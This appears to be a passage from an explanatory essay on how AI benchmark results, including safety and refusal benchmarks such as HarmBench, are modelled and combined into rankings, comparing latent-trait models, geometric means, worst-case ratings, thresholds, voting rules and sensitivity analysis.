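| Model fitted to HarmBench | Log-loss | Mean probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
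| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 0.625 |
| One trait, all discriminations equal | 0.330 | 0.719 |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 0.725 |
| Three named traits, two-parameter | 0.258 | 0.773 |

The first row makes the case against a single trait look stronger than it is. The second model is a special case of the first, so the first should fit its training responses at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fits much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure went wrong. The fair comparison is between 0.322 for the best one-trait model and 0.258 for the three-trait model. That gap is smaller, but the three-trait model did better in all five random splits of the data.

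The three traits correspond to types of request. The 199 standard items ask directly for something harmful, the 99 contextual items put such a request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items ask for protected text that a model might have memorised. Standard and contextual items correlate strongly, at 0.785, but copyright items correlate with the other two types at only 0.451 and 0.603.

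Copyright items are different because a model can pass them without refusing anything. If it never memorised a song, it can't reproduce the lyrics. Results on these items therefore depend largely on what was in the training data and how much of it the model retained. Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a model's score can improve because it has memorised less text.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.293 and the model with two had 0.278. The second trait still helped in every split, but the gap was 0.015, compared with 0.064 when the copyright items were included. The two gaps are only roughly comparable because they come from different items and slightly different models. Still, most of the evidence against a single trait in HarmBench seems to come from the copyright items, and the other 298 items may come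 fairly close to measuring one trait.

Another check compares OpenAI and Anthropic models. If only one trait matters, models from the two companies with the same level of it should be equally likely to pass any given item. On HarmBench, 13 items failed this check with a single score for the whole benchmark, but only one failed with separate scores for the three types of request. So some apparent differences between the companies may come from mixing types of request. But the separate scores are calculated from the same items, so they could also be hiding real differences.

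### What a small pool of models limits

Tests for people often have thousands of takers and far fewer items. AI benchmarks have many items and few models, and the models aren't independent. Of the 81 models in the HarmBench audit, 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one developer share data and training methods. The audit therefore provides less information than 81 unrelated test takers would. It can show that one trait is too few for these models, but not how many are needed. Seven traits, one for each subject area in HarmBench, predicted the hidden responses about as well as three (0.255 against 0.258).

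Estimates for single items are even less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Those items had only 28 per cent as much discrimination in the second half. The figure rose to 68 per cent when they added a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four common ways of fitting these models under 18,000 simulated conditions. The traditional methods can become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or when the models form clusters, as real ones do. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows the paper's advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether fitting it again recovers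 the same values. This check seems a sensible minimum for anyone who publishes a trait score.

### Capability indices

Results on capability tests come closer to measuring a single trait. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a median correlation of 0.916 between scores on 56 subjects in a large multiple-choice exam. They used results from 4,272 models, although most of those were variants of a few base models.

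Epoch uses this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method applies the two-parameter formula to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of a pass on one item. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, as model Z linked the easy test and the hard one. Epoch fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In Epoch's example, a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on the WeirdML benchmark, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

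Epoch compares the index to an IQ test. A value such as 145 means nothing alone, but differences between values are meaningful, and Epoch says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Whether this holds depends on the choice of curve, as it does for any *θ*.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half the variance in Epoch's data, hardly more than the 47 per cent that one factor explains in the safety data. The two analyses used different methods, but the share of variance clearly doesn't distinguish the two cases. In Epoch's data, all the benchmarks have positive weights in the main component, and only one other component might be more than noise. In the safety data, scores on some benchmarks tend to fall as others rise, and there is good evidence for at least a second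 factor.

Even strong correlations don't prove that measures reflect a single trait. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch's essay describes two possible explanations for its pattern in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same either way. The essay counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. That component favours agentic tasks over vision and mathematics, and the models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, whose developer has concentrated on agentic coding.

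Models' release dates have an effect similar to that of the children's ages. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so including old models raises the correlations between benchmarks. The same set of tests can therefore appear to measure one trait in a pool of old and new models, but several traits when all the models are from the same year.

Benchmarks can also share a trait other than the one they are meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites an earlier finding that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. An average of such benchmarks might easily meet the one-trait requirement, but it would measure capability under the label of safety. For this reason, psychometricians want evidence that a test's scores correlate weakly with measures of other traits, as well as strongly with other measures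 of the same trait.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, uses a one-parameter version in which all items discriminate equally. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times as high. CAISI weighted five subject areas, such as mathematics and hacking, equally when fitting the scale. Even a score based on a latent trait therefore depends on a value judgement about what counts as overall capability.

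CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives one number for overall capability but reports its safety results, on safeguards and on resistance to attacks that hijack agents, separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. An average of its refusal rates would have hidden this difference.

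### Scores that define their subject

Many useful scores would fail the one-trait test. Measures of socioeconomic status, for example, often combine income, education and occupation. Somebody who loses a well-paid job drops in status but keeps their education. On this understanding, income is part of what status means, so status isn't a hidden cause of income.

Measurement researchers call this a formative model, and the thermometer kind a reflective one. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) writes the two as follows, with *η* for the thing measured and *x*ᵢ for each result:

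- Reflective: *x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ
- Formative: *η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + … + *γ*ₙ*x*ₙ + *ζ*

In the first model, the trait produces each result, with some error *ε*ᵢ. In the second, the results make up the quantity being measured, and *ζ* is whatever they leave out. *λ*ᵢ is the strength of the link between the trait and result *i*, which researchers estimate from correlations, whereas *γ*ᵢ is the weight given to result *i*.

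| | Reflective | Formative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two results are negatively correlated | Evidence against a shared scale, unless one is reversed | No objection |
| Somebody adds a near-copy of a test | The estimate becomes more precise | One part of the subject counts twice |
| Somebody drops a test | The estimate becomes less precise | The subject changes |

An evaluator could therefore define safety as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. It would no longer matter that the first two conflict in current AI models, or that the third is unrelated to strictness. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard would not need to be reversed. But averaging HarmBench and SORRY-Bench as separate components, which is good practice in the reflective model, would now count refusals twice.

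The same name can fit both models. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* points out that status could instead be an underlying social position that leads to a good income and a good education. Anyone who takes this view has to explain how status produces them, because correlations alone aren't enough. The Future of Life Institute's index can be read in the same two ways. A whistleblowing policy might be a sign that a company is conscientious, in which case other signs could replace it. It might instead be part of responsible conduct, in which case nothing else can replace it, though other results may still offset its absence in a sum.

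The formative reply seems right, and it means that a low correlation between components can't by itself discredit a composite. But the main attraction of the psychometric view is that data help to choose the components and the weights. If a score defines what it measures, those choices need some other justification.

The components of a formative score have to cover the whole subject. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) treats this check as mandatory for formative scores and merely useful for reflective ones. A reflective measure of refusal can leave out some kinds of harmful request if the others reveal the same tendency, but a definition of safety that leaves out help with biological weapons is incomplete, regardless of how its components correlate. The weights also have to be defensible as exchange rates between the components. HELM Safety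 gives three of its five equal shares to tests made up of harmful requests, and anyone who presents the result as a definition of safety should be able to explain why that proportion is right.

If such a score is correlated with an outcome, that also doesn't show that *η* causes the outcome. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) shows that in both models the separate results, rather than *η*, may have the effects. For example, companies with higher safety scores might have fewer incidents only because they fix reported problems faster. A company that raised its score by adding watermarks would then have just as many incidents as before.

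## The view that safety results should be combined without adding

A weighted sum always allows compensation, where a good result on one component offsets a bad result on another, whether the weights come from exchange rates or from a fitted trait. A model could help people build biological weapons and still score higher than other models because it is truthful and well calibrated.

People who object to adding safety results can multiply them, use only the worst one, or require a minimum for each. They can also keep the results separate and, if they need an overall ranking, treat each test's ranking of the systems as a vote. All of these methods require value judgements, though in different places.

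### Multiplying the results

Multiplying refusal rate by time ranks model A above model B (1.90 against 1.68 in hours), whatever the unit of time. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, proved a more general result. Suppose every component is a positive quantity on a ratio scale, and each has its own unit that can change independently. The only rankings that survive every change of units are then rankings by a weighted geometric mean:

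score = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ

The theorem assumes that higher values are always better and that the ranking is continuous, so a tiny change in a result can't cause a jump in how good a system is.

If a ranking of systems by two results must not depend on the units, it must follow a weighted geometric mean. The proof uses logarithms, as the proof of the Pi theorem does. Each system is a point whose coordinates are the logarithms of its two results. Changing a unit multiplies a result by a constant, which shifts all the points by the same distance along one axis, and the ranking must stay the same under every such shift. So if a step leads from one system to an equally good one, the same step must do so from any starting point, as must the step taken twice or backwards. Half the step must too, because if it led to a better system, the other half would lead to a still better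 one, and the whole step would not lead to an equally good system. By continuity, this holds for every multiple of the step. Equally good systems therefore lie on parallel straight lines, so the ranking follows a weighted sum of the logarithms, which gives the same order as a weighted geometric mean.

Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, illustrates the result with Dutch pollution data.

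| | 1980 | 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sulphur dioxide, kilograms per hectare | 210 | 200 |
| Phosphorus, thousands of tonnes | 306 | 310 |
| Arithmetic mean | 258 | 255 |
| Arithmetic mean, with phosphorus in hundreds of tonnes | 1,635 | 1,650 |
| Geometric mean | 253.5 | 249.0 |
| Geometric mean, with phosphorus in hundreds of tonnes | 801.6 | 787.4 |

The arithmetic mean falls or rises depending on the unit of phosphorus, while the geometric mean falls either way. Welsch also lists the rankings that survive on other kinds of scale:

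| Scales of the components | Rankings that survive |
| --- | --- |
| Ratio, each with its own unit | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio, with a common unit | Many, including both kinds of mean |
| Interval, with a common unit but separate zeros | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval, each with its own unit and zero | Rankings by one component alone |
| One ratio and one interval, changing independently | Rankings by one component alone |

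Multiplying therefore doesn't solve the problem for interval scales. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, give temperatures of 20°C in Berlin and 27.5°C in New York on 15 May, and 30°C in Berlin and 18°C in New York on 1 June. The products for May and June are 550 and 540 in Celsius, which makes May look warmer, but 88,136 and 88,262 in kelvins, which makes June look warmer.

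A refusal rate causes a different problem because it has no unit to change. With models A and B, only the unit of time is arbitrary. By a similar argument, the ranking must then follow time × *h*(refusal rate), but *h* can be any positive, increasing function. One choice is the refusal rate itself. Another is 1 divided by the failure rate, the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The two choices can disagree, as they do for these models:

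| | Refusal rate | Time | Refusal rate × time | Time ÷ failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model E | 0.98 | 2.0 hours | 1.96 | 100 |
| Model F | 0.96 | 2.5 hours | 2.40 | 62.5 |

F scores higher on the product and E scores higher on the quotient, whether time is measured in hours or minutes. Raising the refusal rate from 0.96 to 0.98 increases the product by only 2 per cent, but it halves the failure rate and so doubles the quotient. Someone who expects harm to be proportional to the number of harmful answers has a good reason to prefer the quotient, but that reason is unrelated to units.

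Choosing the exponents also requires a value judgement. B would rank above A if the exponent on time were more than about 3.5 times the exponent on the refusal rate.

People like geometric means partly because of how they handle units, and partly because they limit how far a high result can offset a low one. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, point out that geometric means penalise uneven results, and give the Human Development Index as an example. Results of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. If any result is zero, the geometric mean is zero however high the others are, as with BLEU.

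This protection works when higher results are better, but the effect reverses for harms. Failure rates of 0.19 and 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.044, while two failure rates of 0.10 have a geometric mean of 0.10. The uneven system looks safer, although it fails almost a fifth of one test. Welsch calls the geometric mean relatively prudent even for pollutant loads, but there it lets a cut in one load offset a larger rise in another than a sum would. If two loads of 100 become 250 and 40, their product stays the same, but no cut in the smaller load could bring their sum back to 200, because the larger load alone exceeds that.

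Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, chose a geometric mean for another reason. They measured the energy that 86 downloadable models used on seven benchmarks. All seven results were in watt-hours, so Yang and Armour could have added them, but a coding benchmark would then have accounted for 27 to 36 per cent of the variation between models, and an instruction-following test for only 3 to 7 per cent. With the geometric mean, each benchmark accounted for 9 to 20 per cent. The geometric mean also keeps the ranking the same when adding questions to a benchmark multiplies every model's energy on it by the same factor.

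The choice made little difference here, since the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.985. But a geometric mean doesn't preserve the total, which somebody paying the electricity bill would want to know.

### Using the worst result

OpenAI used to rate each model's risk in several categories and take the highest rating as the overall one. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category, so GPT-4o was medium overall. The *o3-mini System Card* lists medium ratings for persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a low rating for cybersecurity, so o3-mini was also medium overall.

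This rule uses only the worst result, so good results can't offset it. One borderline bad rating counts as much as three clear ones, and a developer gets no credit for improving anything but the worst result.

Using the lowest score as the overall score makes most sense when a single failure undermines everything else. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade the independence of AI audits this way. They give separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, how few components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering, then take the lowest as the overall grade. If an AI auditor runs on the same model as the system it checks, both may miss the same faults, and tamper-proof records wouldn't prevent that.

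Even so, when Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules, multiplying did slightly better than taking the minimum. The minimum rarely overstated what an audit was worth, but it gave the same grade to audits that differed in worth. For example, an audit with grades of 3, 3 and 1 gets the same overall grade as one with three 1s.

Finding the worst result also requires a common scale. Models A and B can each be scored by the lower of two numbers, their refusal rate and their time. If time is in hours, the refusal rate is lower for both models, and A wins by 0.95 to 0.80. With time in eight-hour working days, the time is lower for both, and B wins by 0.2625 to 0.25. So somebody has to decide which refusal rate is as bad as which time. This is easier than choosing an exchange rate, because it only requires matching levels, as the Air Quality Index does for pollutants. But OpenAI still had to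 decide what would make a model's persuasion as serious as a medium risk in cybersecurity.

A rating based on the worst result depends more on the choice of categories than an average does. Adding a test can make the worst result worse but never better, so a thoroughly tested model may look more dangerous than one with little testing. Removing a category has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025. Without that category, GPT-4o's overall rating under the old rule would have been low.

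### Setting minimums before ranking

Elliot Temple advised the hospital to accept only a chatbot that passes on every factor. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for requiring a minimum on each factor. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but its argument applies to any weighted average of results between 0 and 1.

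Suppose the weights are all positive and add up to 1, and one critical component has weight *w*. System G scores 0 on the critical component and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − *w*. System H scores *b* on every component, so its average is *b*. If *b* is above 0 but below 1 − *w*, G has the higher average although H does better on the critical component. Such a *b* always exists, so no choice of positive weights can rule out this problem, which Lonkar calls compensatory masking.

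System G scores 1 on five of six equally weighted tests and 0 on the other, so its average is 0.83. It therefore ranks above a system that scores 0.80 on all six, even if the test G fails is the one that checks whether a system refuses to help with biological weapons.

More weight on the critical component only partly stops high scores elsewhere from making up for a failure on it. Suppose the lowest acceptable score on that component is 0.90. If its weight is above 0.53, a system that scores 0 on it can't outrank one that scores at least 0.90. But unless the weight is above 0.99, a system that scores 0.89 on it and 1 on everything else can still outrank one that scores 0.90 on it and 0 on everything else. Geometric means also let high scores make up for a failure. A system that scores 0.1 on the critical test and 1 on five others has a geometric mean of 0.68, so it outranks a system that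 scores 0.60 on all six.

Lonkar allows composite scores, writing that "a score may rank systems after feasibility has been established". This means evaluators should first exclude the systems that fail a minimum, then compare the rest.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an ordinary weighted sum with a cap. It scores AI agents from 0 to 100 on ten components, such as planning, memory and security. If security, faithfulness to tool output, or consistent execution scores 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so without the cap an agent that scored 0 on security could still total 92.

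Because of the cap, a small change in one component can cause a large jump in the total. An agent with 29.9 for security and 100 for everything else gets 30, but one with 30 for security gets 94.4. The cap also applies to only three components, so an agent could score 0 for alignment and still get 90. Nag and colleagues then average the totals over nine tasks, which again lets high scores make up for a low one. An agent that gets 30 on one task and 100 on the other eight has a mean of 92.2.

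Any threshold discards differences between the systems on the same side of it, and somebody has to decide where to put it. With models A and B, that decision can produce any outcome:

| Minimum refusal rate | Minimum time | Models that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 1 hour | A and B |
| 0.90 | 1 hour | A |
| 0.75 | 2.05 hours | B |
| 0.90 | 2.05 hours | Neither |

Lonkar therefore wants the people responsible for the risk to set thresholds before they see the test results. Otherwise they could choose the row of the table that gives them the model they already prefer.

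OpenAI's current framework also uses thresholds, though they are levels of dangerous capability that trigger precautions. The 2025 update reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that neither model reached High in any of three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and a low level of biological capability would not have offset that.

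The words "could not rule out" matter, because a test result is only an estimate. Lonkar recommends comparing the threshold with an upper confidence limit on the error rate, not with the observed rate. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For example, if a model complies with none of 200 harmful requests, the upper limit on its compliance rate is still 1.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 requests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Similar requests provide less information than independent ones, so evaluators would need more of them.

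Requiring systems to meet several thresholds at once can also exclude good ones by chance. If a system that deserves to pass has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. Making each test more lenient would help that system, but dangerous systems would also pass more often.

Thresholds don't rank the systems that pass. One can rank them without adding by comparing them on the most important measure and using the next one only to break ties. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) tested this on 146 votes in which people chose between two driving paths.

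| Rule | Agreement with the votes |
| --- | --- |
| Path's score, then distance from the target, then length | 84.9% |
| Path's score only | 72.9% |
| Path's score, then length, then distance from the target | 72.6% |
| Equally weighted sum of all three | 65.1% |

The best priority order clearly beat the sum, but the evidence is limited. Using the path's score alone left only three pairs of paths tied, and the votes on those pairs account for the whole difference between 72.9 and 84.9 per cent. When the first measure in a priority order rarely produces ties, the later measures have almost no influence. A model that refuses 95.1 per cent of harmful requests would rank above one that refuses 95.0 per cent, even if the second held out ten times as long.

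### Reporting a profile

An evaluator can avoid these rules by publishing a profile, a list of separate results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this for four checks on an agent's test result: whether regrading confirms a pass, whether the answer rests on evidence, whether the agent made false claims, and whether the result stays the same when the agent repeats the task. The argument for keeping them separate is that each failure calls for a different response, and an average would hide which check failed. The paper combines the checks as "a gate, not a score", so a result counts as trusted only if it passes all four.

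A profile can still rank some systems. If one system is at least as good as another on every component and better on at least one, it is better at any exchange rate. Yang and Armour compared models this way on capability and energy use. Google's Gemma did better than IBM's Granite on both, scoring 79.5 points to Granite's 77.6 and using 49 watt-hours to Granite's 1,307. In their main comparison, all but 21 of the 82 combinations of model and settings were beaten in this way by another in the same group.

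They decided against dividing capability by energy because the ratio can favour models that use little energy but perform badly. A model that scores 20 points using 1 watt-hour would rank above one that scores 80 points using 10, even though the first model may be useless.

This method can rank fewer pairs of models as the number of components grows. If the tests are unrelated and there are no ties, one of two models wins every test about half the time with two tests, but only about 3 per cent of the time with six. In the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each win three of the six tests, so their profiles alone don't give a ranking.

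Publishing a profile lets readers decide how to trade one result off against another, but the publisher still chooses which results to list. An entry can also be a composite. Yang and Armour's capability figure is an arithmetic mean of seven benchmark scores, and their energy figure is a geometric mean. Comparing systems on these two figures might fail to rule out a system that is worse than another on almost every individual benchmark.

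### Letting the tests vote

If people need a ranking but don't trust the distances between results, they can treat each test's ranking of the models as a vote. The combined ranking then depends only on the order of the models on each test, so the units and the distance between a D− and an F don't matter.

The obvious rule is to rank one model above another if it wins on more of the tests. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on results from a large multiple-choice exam. On its questions about formal logic, three models had these results, with lower values better for time and length:

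| | Accuracy | Time, seconds | Length, bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The majority votes therefore form a cycle and don't produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

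The Borda rule avoids cycles by averaging each model's places on the tests, but adding another model can reverse the order of two existing ones. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2. Llama 2 was less accurate than every other model, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore moved Claude down a place for speed and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged, which put GPT-3.5 above Claude overall. Adding a model caused reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

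The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this sort. With at least three models and two tests, no rule can meet all these conditions:

- It turns every possible combination of test rankings into an overall ranking without cycles.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
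- No single test always decides the order of every pair that it doesn't tie.

Majority voting fails the first condition and the Borda rule fails the third. Ranking by priority fails the fourth, because the most important measure determines the ranking unless there is a tie. An evaluator who wants a voting rule therefore has to choose which condition to give up, or know in advance that some combinations of rankings won't occur.

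Welsch notes that the third condition matters little if the list of things to rank is fixed. A list of countries may be fixed, but developers keep releasing new models. Weighted sums of raw results aren't subject to Arrow's theorem because they use the sizes of the differences between results as well as their order, but using those sizes is also why they need exchange rates.

Cycles are less common when the tests agree. Gordienko and colleagues describe several patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, such as when the models can be arranged in a line so that each test ranks one model highest and the models on either side lower the further they are from it. Across many sets of models, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but only 81 per cent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting therefore works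 best when the tests measure nearly the same trait, which is also when averaging them causes the fewest problems.

If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If none exists, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had an overall winner. 18 of the other 19 gave a shorter list to choose from.

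More elaborate rules can break some cycles. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes one rule that accepts the largest victories first and skips any that would complete a cycle, and another that ranks models by their worst defeat. Neither helps in the formal logic example, because every victory is by two votes to one. The Borda rule can't separate the models either, since each comes first, second and third once.

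Voting discards the size of every difference. In that example, GPT-4 gets 65 per cent of the questions right and GPT-3.5 only 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 still wins because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter. A model that was catastrophically bad on one safety test could also win by being slightly better on two others, so voting doesn't prevent the kind of masking that Lonkar describes.

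The value judgement lies in choosing which measures count as voters. The exam's results include four slightly different measures of accuracy. If three of them counted as voters instead of one, and all three ranked the models in the same order, the cycle would disappear and GPT-4 would come first.

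## Whether rankings survive other reasonable choices

An evaluator who averages unlike results has to choose weights, a scale and a formula, and critics can object to all three. But if every defensible combination ranks the models in the same order, the choice hardly matters in practice.

Suppose the evaluator divides times by a cap of 10 hours, so that model A's 2.0 hours become 0.20 and model B's 2.1 hours become 0.21. Their refusal rates are 0.95 and 0.80. With a weight of *w* on refusals and 1 − *w* on time, A leads if

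0.15 × *w* > 0.01 × (1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.0625

A therefore ranks first whenever the weight on refusals is above 6.25 per cent. At exactly 6.25 per cent, the weights imply the implausible trade described earlier, 40 minutes of resistance for all refusals. Anyone who wants B to rank first has to defend a trade at least that extreme.

### Sensitivity analysis

Varying the weight tests only one choice. A sensitivity analysis tests several together:

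1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, with the alternatives for each.
2. Recompute the scores under every combination of alternatives.
3. Report the range of ranks for each system and, for each pair, the share of combinations that put them in the same order.

This example adds model D from the discussion of min-max scaling. Model D has a refusal rate of 0.80 and holds out for 6.0 hours. The cap could be 8, 10 or 24 hours, and the weight on refusals could be 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The formula could be a weighted arithmetic mean, a weighted geometric mean, or the lower of the two results. Changing the cap doesn't change the order of the geometric means, and taking the lower result involves no weights, so 15 distinct combinations remain.

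| Formula | Combinations | A ahead of B | A ahead of D | D ahead of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower result | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 2 | 15 |

D always beats B because it refuses as often and holds out longer. A beats B in 80 per cent of the combinations and loses only when the formula uses just the lower of the two results, which here is always the time. A beats D only with an arithmetic mean, a 75 per cent weight on refusals and a cap of 10 or 24 hours. A's rank therefore ranges from first to third, B's from second to third, and D's from first to second.

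The 80 per cent depends on which alternatives are on the list, so it isn't the probability that A is safer than B. Dropping the lower-result formula would raise it to 100, and a short list of alternatives close to the original choices can make almost any ranking look robust. The ranking also depends on the caps. If the evaluator gives no credit for the first two hours and full credit at two and a half, A leads B on the arithmetic mean only when refusals have more than 57 per cent of the weight.

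Builders of country indices often distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the ranks vary, from sensitivity analysis in a narrower sense, which traces that variation to particular choices. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) includes both in assessing a 38-indicator index of how countries govern AI. In the example above, whether A or B ranks higher depends on the formula, and whether A or D ranks higher depends on the weight and the cap as well.

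### Rankings that hardly changed

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require looking up data with software tools. It used nine metrics. A program computes three of them, such as whether the model chose the right tools, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model grades the other six from 1 to 5. The overall score is the mean of all nine after dividing the six grades by 5.

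They compared the published ranking with several alternatives using Kendall's *τ*:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's *τ* ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses one of them, which gives a *τ* of (77 − 1) ÷ 78 = 0.974.

| Change to the FinTrace score | Pairs reversed |
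| --- | --- |
| Leave out one metric at a time | None for five metrics, one for each of the other four |
| Equal weight for the computed metrics and the graded ones | One |
| Equal weight for tool use, process and outcome | One |
| Median instead of mean | One |
| A different language model as judge | Two |

The regroupings and the median all swap the models in eighth and ninth place, but their scores (0.589 and 0.585) are so close that the reversal matters little. The same three models stay in the top three throughout, though the new judge swaps second and third.

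The ranking is stable because of how the models score on the individual metrics. Claude Opus 4.6, in first place, does at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, in second, on all nine metrics, so no set of positive weights could put Sonnet ahead. Qwen-3.5-9B, in last place, has perfect scores on the two efficiency metrics, but only because it does so little. With equal weights within each group of metrics, it would overtake Opus only if those two metrics had about 93 per cent of the total weight.

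First place is less secure against GPT-5.4, which ranks third overall but scores highest for factually correct final answers. GPT-5.4 would lead if that metric had more than about 48 per cent of the weight and the other eight metrics shared the rest equally. A bank that mainly wants correct answers could easily defend such a weight. None of the regroupings by Cao and colleagues gives the metric more than a sixth of the weight, so their analysis doesn't test this choice.

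A safety ranking has passed a similar test. *SPQR* (2025) ranks 11 methods for making image generators safer, combining safety with image quality, adherence to the prompt and robustness to later training. The top three methods are the same in all nine variants of the scaling, the weights and a parameter in the robustness score, and the lowest rank correlation with the published ranking is 0.964. Some variants double or triple the weight of one component, which is a more demanding test than dropping one metric in nine.

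### Different formulas and different samples

A ranking can stay the same under every formula for combining scores and still depend on which cases were in the test. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) compares two models that predict whether borrowers will repay a loan, a logistic regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). It measures their accuracy, explainability and robustness on 300 test cases, then combines the results using three kinds of mean and TOPSIS, a method based on distances from an ideal result and from the worst one.

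| Formula | Logistic regression (95% interval) | Random forest (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
| Quadratic mean | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) |

The random forest leads under all four formulas, but the two models' intervals overlap for three of them and touch for the geometric mean. This doesn't prove that the models are tied, because both were tested on the same cases and an unusually hard sample could lower both scores together. An interval for the difference between the scores would be a better test.

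To get the intervals, Sokolov and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of 300 cases from the test data, allowing repeats within each sample, and recomputed all three results on each one. This method also captures correlations between the errors in the three results. They used the estimated errors to build a confidence region, which gives plausible combinations of results instead of a separate range for each.

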